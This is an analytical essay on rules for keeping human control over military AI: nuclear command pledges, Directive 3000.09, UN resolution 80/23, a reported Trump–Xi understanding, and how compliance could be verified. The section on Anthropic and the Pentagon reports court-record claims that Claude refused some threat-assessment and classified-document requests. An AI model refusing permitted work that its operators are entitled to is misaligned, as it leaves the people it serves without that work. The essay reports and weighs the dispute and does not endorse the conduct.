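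Listing their own options before reading the software's would also help officers notice omissions. Kahn and colleagues tested whether people accept a wrong answer, but their design could not test whether people notice that something is missing. An officer can check the fuel figures in a plan to send a brigade, but nothing in the plan prompts him to ask why none of the options involves talking to the other side. If he has already written "call their defence minister" on his own list, he will notice that the software left it out.

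Another easy check on a language model is to ask it the same question several times. If three answers recommend waiting and two recommend a nuclear threat, the officer knows that its advice is inconsistent. Five identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same model and the same data.

Armed forces could test whether officers catch errors in plans drafted by software. Airport security staff are tested with images of fake weapons inserted into their X-ray screens, and a headquarters could plant mistakes in draft plans in the same way. If officers review 100 plans containing ten planted errors and find nine, their review is effective. Their approval rate alone would not show this, because a 99% rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the officers have stopped reading the plans.

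## Rules that keep military decisions with people

Officers can catch a machine's errors only if the machine has to wait for their approval. Governments have written several rules about when it needs approval, but most cover only nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive covers other weapons that can fire by themselves, but hardly any rules written for AI cover orders to move troops.

| Rule | Key words | Legal force |
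|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | An internal Pentagon order, which the Pentagon can rewrite |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | A statute, but one that states a policy |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A political statement |
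| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| US report to the nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | A policy that a president can change |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | One official's spoken account |

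### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has switched them on. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, but three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive calls for "appropriate" human judgement, which could mean approving every shot or deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

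The senior review has an exemption for weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits this description if its crew is watching. It still needs realistic testing, including against an adversary trying to defeat it.

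The 2012 version had a similar exemption, but its limit was worded differently, excluding "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version added networked defence of bases, in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects, so a distant launcher in Golden Dome might qualify. An interceptor in orbit that attacks a rocket over another country is much harder to describe as "local defense", so on a plain reading it would need the full review. But Breaking Defense points out that the deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for an "urgent military need".

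Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

A War on the Rocks article defends the emphasis on judgement and argues for dropping talk of loops. People exercise judgement when they authorise force before deploying a weapon, and they do not continuously supervise even many conventional weapons after that. Authorising force in advance works well for a missile fired at a chosen place on a chosen day, but less well for a defence system that stays on for months, because the officer who switches it on cannot know what will be in the sky months later.

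The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

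### Promises about nuclear weapons

Congress wrote only one of these rules, Section 1638. Under that section, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, AI "should not compromise" the principle that people take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The quoted sentence states a policy but sets no penalty. It also applies only after the president decides, so it doesn't cover software used to warn him that an attack is under way.

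In a May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president and executing his decisions. The United States, Britain and France made much the same promise in 2022. The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than either because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could assess the warning, draft the options and transmit the order without violating it.

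Other nuclear powers word the commitment differently. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons at all times. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. This objection is correct, though it may also be convenient for Russia. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

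### The vote on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than the American and Chinese statements. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, and urges nuclear states to declare that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. It also asks these states to publish their policies and, where national security allows, to tell other governments how they apply those policies.

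The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

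Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons that several of them gave:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. China gave a similar reason for abstaining.
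- Pakistan said the text overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose.

The Western objection is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason to vote against human control, which all three governments had already promised. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their behaviour. The American position on a broader resolution about military AI supports this reading. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but now warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime".

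The Assembly put nuclear command and AI on its agenda again for the session that began in autumn 2026, but no follow-up resolution seems to have been reported by 5 December. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic matters, passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution expressly excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

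In a separate appeal, 75 states at a conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed countries to keep the weapons entirely under human control, but all nine of those countries did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing.

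He first said people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover even the interception of a single missile. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might not cover a single interception. Finally, he said no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Under that last version, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose every target for days. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

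The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary also mentioned no specific limits on military systems, Centrum.cz notes.

No text of the agreement is public. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but that the White House did not answer a request for more detail. In 2024, by contrast, the Chinese government's summary repeated the White House's published nuclear statement, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported at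 the time.

Both governments describe a conversation about human control, so Bessent probably did not invent the agreement. But he is the only source for the limit on "major military actions", so it would be a mistake to treat that limit as a Chinese commitment.

The evidence is stronger for an earlier agreement on AI incidents, because both governments announced the results of the September summit in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments decided to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

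A channel like this could be useful even if the two sides never agree on what human control means. If American software mistakenly put units on alert, an officer could call Beijing and explain before China put its own forces on alert. But the call would work only if the Chinese side answered within minutes and believed the officer. The public statements also do not make clear whether a military malfunction would count as an AI incident or go through the armed forces' own line.

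### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit military use of its AI through contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

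The talks collapsed early in 2026, just before the war with Iran. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work.

Anthropic argues that current AI models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions and says the two exceptions concern broad types of use. The company also says the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

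The Pentagon argues that commanders need to know their software will work when they give a lawful order. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. A similar refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Many people would also prefer that an elected government, rather than a company, decide how the country fights.

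Courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which defines a supply-chain risk narrowly as sabotage or malicious subversion by an adversary. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

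On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

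The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department, although the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

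The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, Anthropic about whether the software is good enough and the Pentagon about who gets to decide that. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires should keep it out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic asked for a safeguard in case that testing failed. The Pentagon could have bought from a competitor instead, and its need for dependable software does not obviously explain why it also barred contractors from using Claude.

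Anthropic's limits were the only rules here that someone outside the government could enforce, by building a refusal into the model. Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent any vendor from enforcing limits this way. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

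### Three decisions under the rules

| Rule | Nuclear launch | Automatic intercept | Order to move troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Applies to a weapon that could choose targets and fire by itself, but not to software that only advises | Applies, with no senior review for supervised local defence | Does not apply |
| Section 1638 | People must carry out the president's decision | Does not apply | Does not apply |
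| Biden–Xi | A person must control the decision | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Resolution 80/23 | People must control and oversee the command system | Does not apply to the interceptor itself | Could apply only to orders sent through nuclear command systems |
| US report, May 2026 | A person must take part in informing the president and executing the decision | Does not apply | Does not apply |
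| Trump–Xi, as Bessent described it | A person must be involved | Unclear | Unclear |

The nuclear rules differ mostly in how they apply to difficult cases, such as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software would order a response the president had chosen in advance. A lawyer could argue that this mode satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision, perhaps three years earlier. Section 1638 might not prevent it either. If crews still turned the keys in the missile silos, they would be taking positive human action to execute the president's decision.

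The May 2026 report would rule out the automatic mode because nobody would be in the loop when the software detected the attack and chose the response. Resolution 80/23 would also rule it out. These two rules address the case most clearly, but the first is a policy that a president can withdraw, and no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

Under the directive, human control of an automatic intercept can consist of switching the system on, setting its limits and watching it. The directive does require a weapon to keep within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or prompt for further input if it cannot. This limit is useful for a battery guarding an air base, but less useful for a missile shield meant to cover a whole country all year.

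The exemption's focus on objects also would not have saved the Tornado jet that a Patriot battery mistook for a missile in 2003. The rule restricts what a weapon is meant to attack, but a weapon can still hit something else by mistake.

A different problem with Bessent's version of the Trump–Xi understanding is that people may learn only afterwards that an intercept was a "major" action. Destroying one stray missile would probably be minor, but an intercept could start a war if it destroyed a Russian rocket that turned out to be carrying a satellite.

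Almost none of these rules cover orders to move troops. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a program that books trains and recalls soldiers from leave. The ordinary chain of command still requires the defense secretary to sign a deployment order, but that requirement does not determine whether software can start the preparations that an adversary would see first.

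The Pentagon's general principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, do apply here. Under them, personnel are responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI. But requiring someone to be responsible is weaker than requiring their approval, since a commander can be responsible for a train he did not know the software had booked. Trump's memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which suggests that a program cannot hold command. It could still act on a commander's behalf.

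Congress could close this gap. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed. A rule for troop movements could require a person to approve the first step that an adversary is likely to notice.

### What could anyone verify?

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers, but human control depends on software permissions and on what operators do. Satellite images can't show whether a launcher needs human approval to fire, and an operator might change that setting in seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding.

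An adversary could sometimes prove that a defence system was automatic. If an interceptor took off one second after the target first became visible to any sensor, nobody would have had time to read a display and approve the shot. But a gap of 30 seconds would prove very little about whether a person approved it, because software can be programmed to delay a launch.

A physical switch would be easier to inspect than a program. A state could wire a launcher so that no signal reached it until a person turned a key, and an inspector could check this by tracing the wires. Nuclear powers are very unlikely to allow foreign inspectors to do this, since they disclose almost nothing about their command systems. The inspection would also show only that someone had to turn the key. If the crew had orders to turn it whenever a light went red, that person would delay the launch by a second but would not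 judge whether to launch.

A government can check its own forces much more thoroughly than a foreign government can. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, so investigators could look at how long an operator spent on each approval and what evidence was on the screen. For a troop movement, they could check whether the defense secretary signed before anyone booked the first train. These checks would reassure a foreign government only if it could see the results.

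A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control gives a rival little information if it can't be verified. If a state that secretly plans to automate its launch is just as likely to make the promise as one that does not, the promise should not change the rival's estimate of whether the state plans to automate. Published procedures, which resolution 80/23 calls for, would be somewhat better evidence, because other states could compare them with what they see in exercises.

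Leaders may still keep unverified promises when they have their own reasons to. Soviet leaders apparently rejected a fully automatic Perimeter though no treaty required them to, and few presidents would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. Leaders have much less reason to keep decisions about interceptors and troop trains with people, because they give up little power by delegating them and may gain time.
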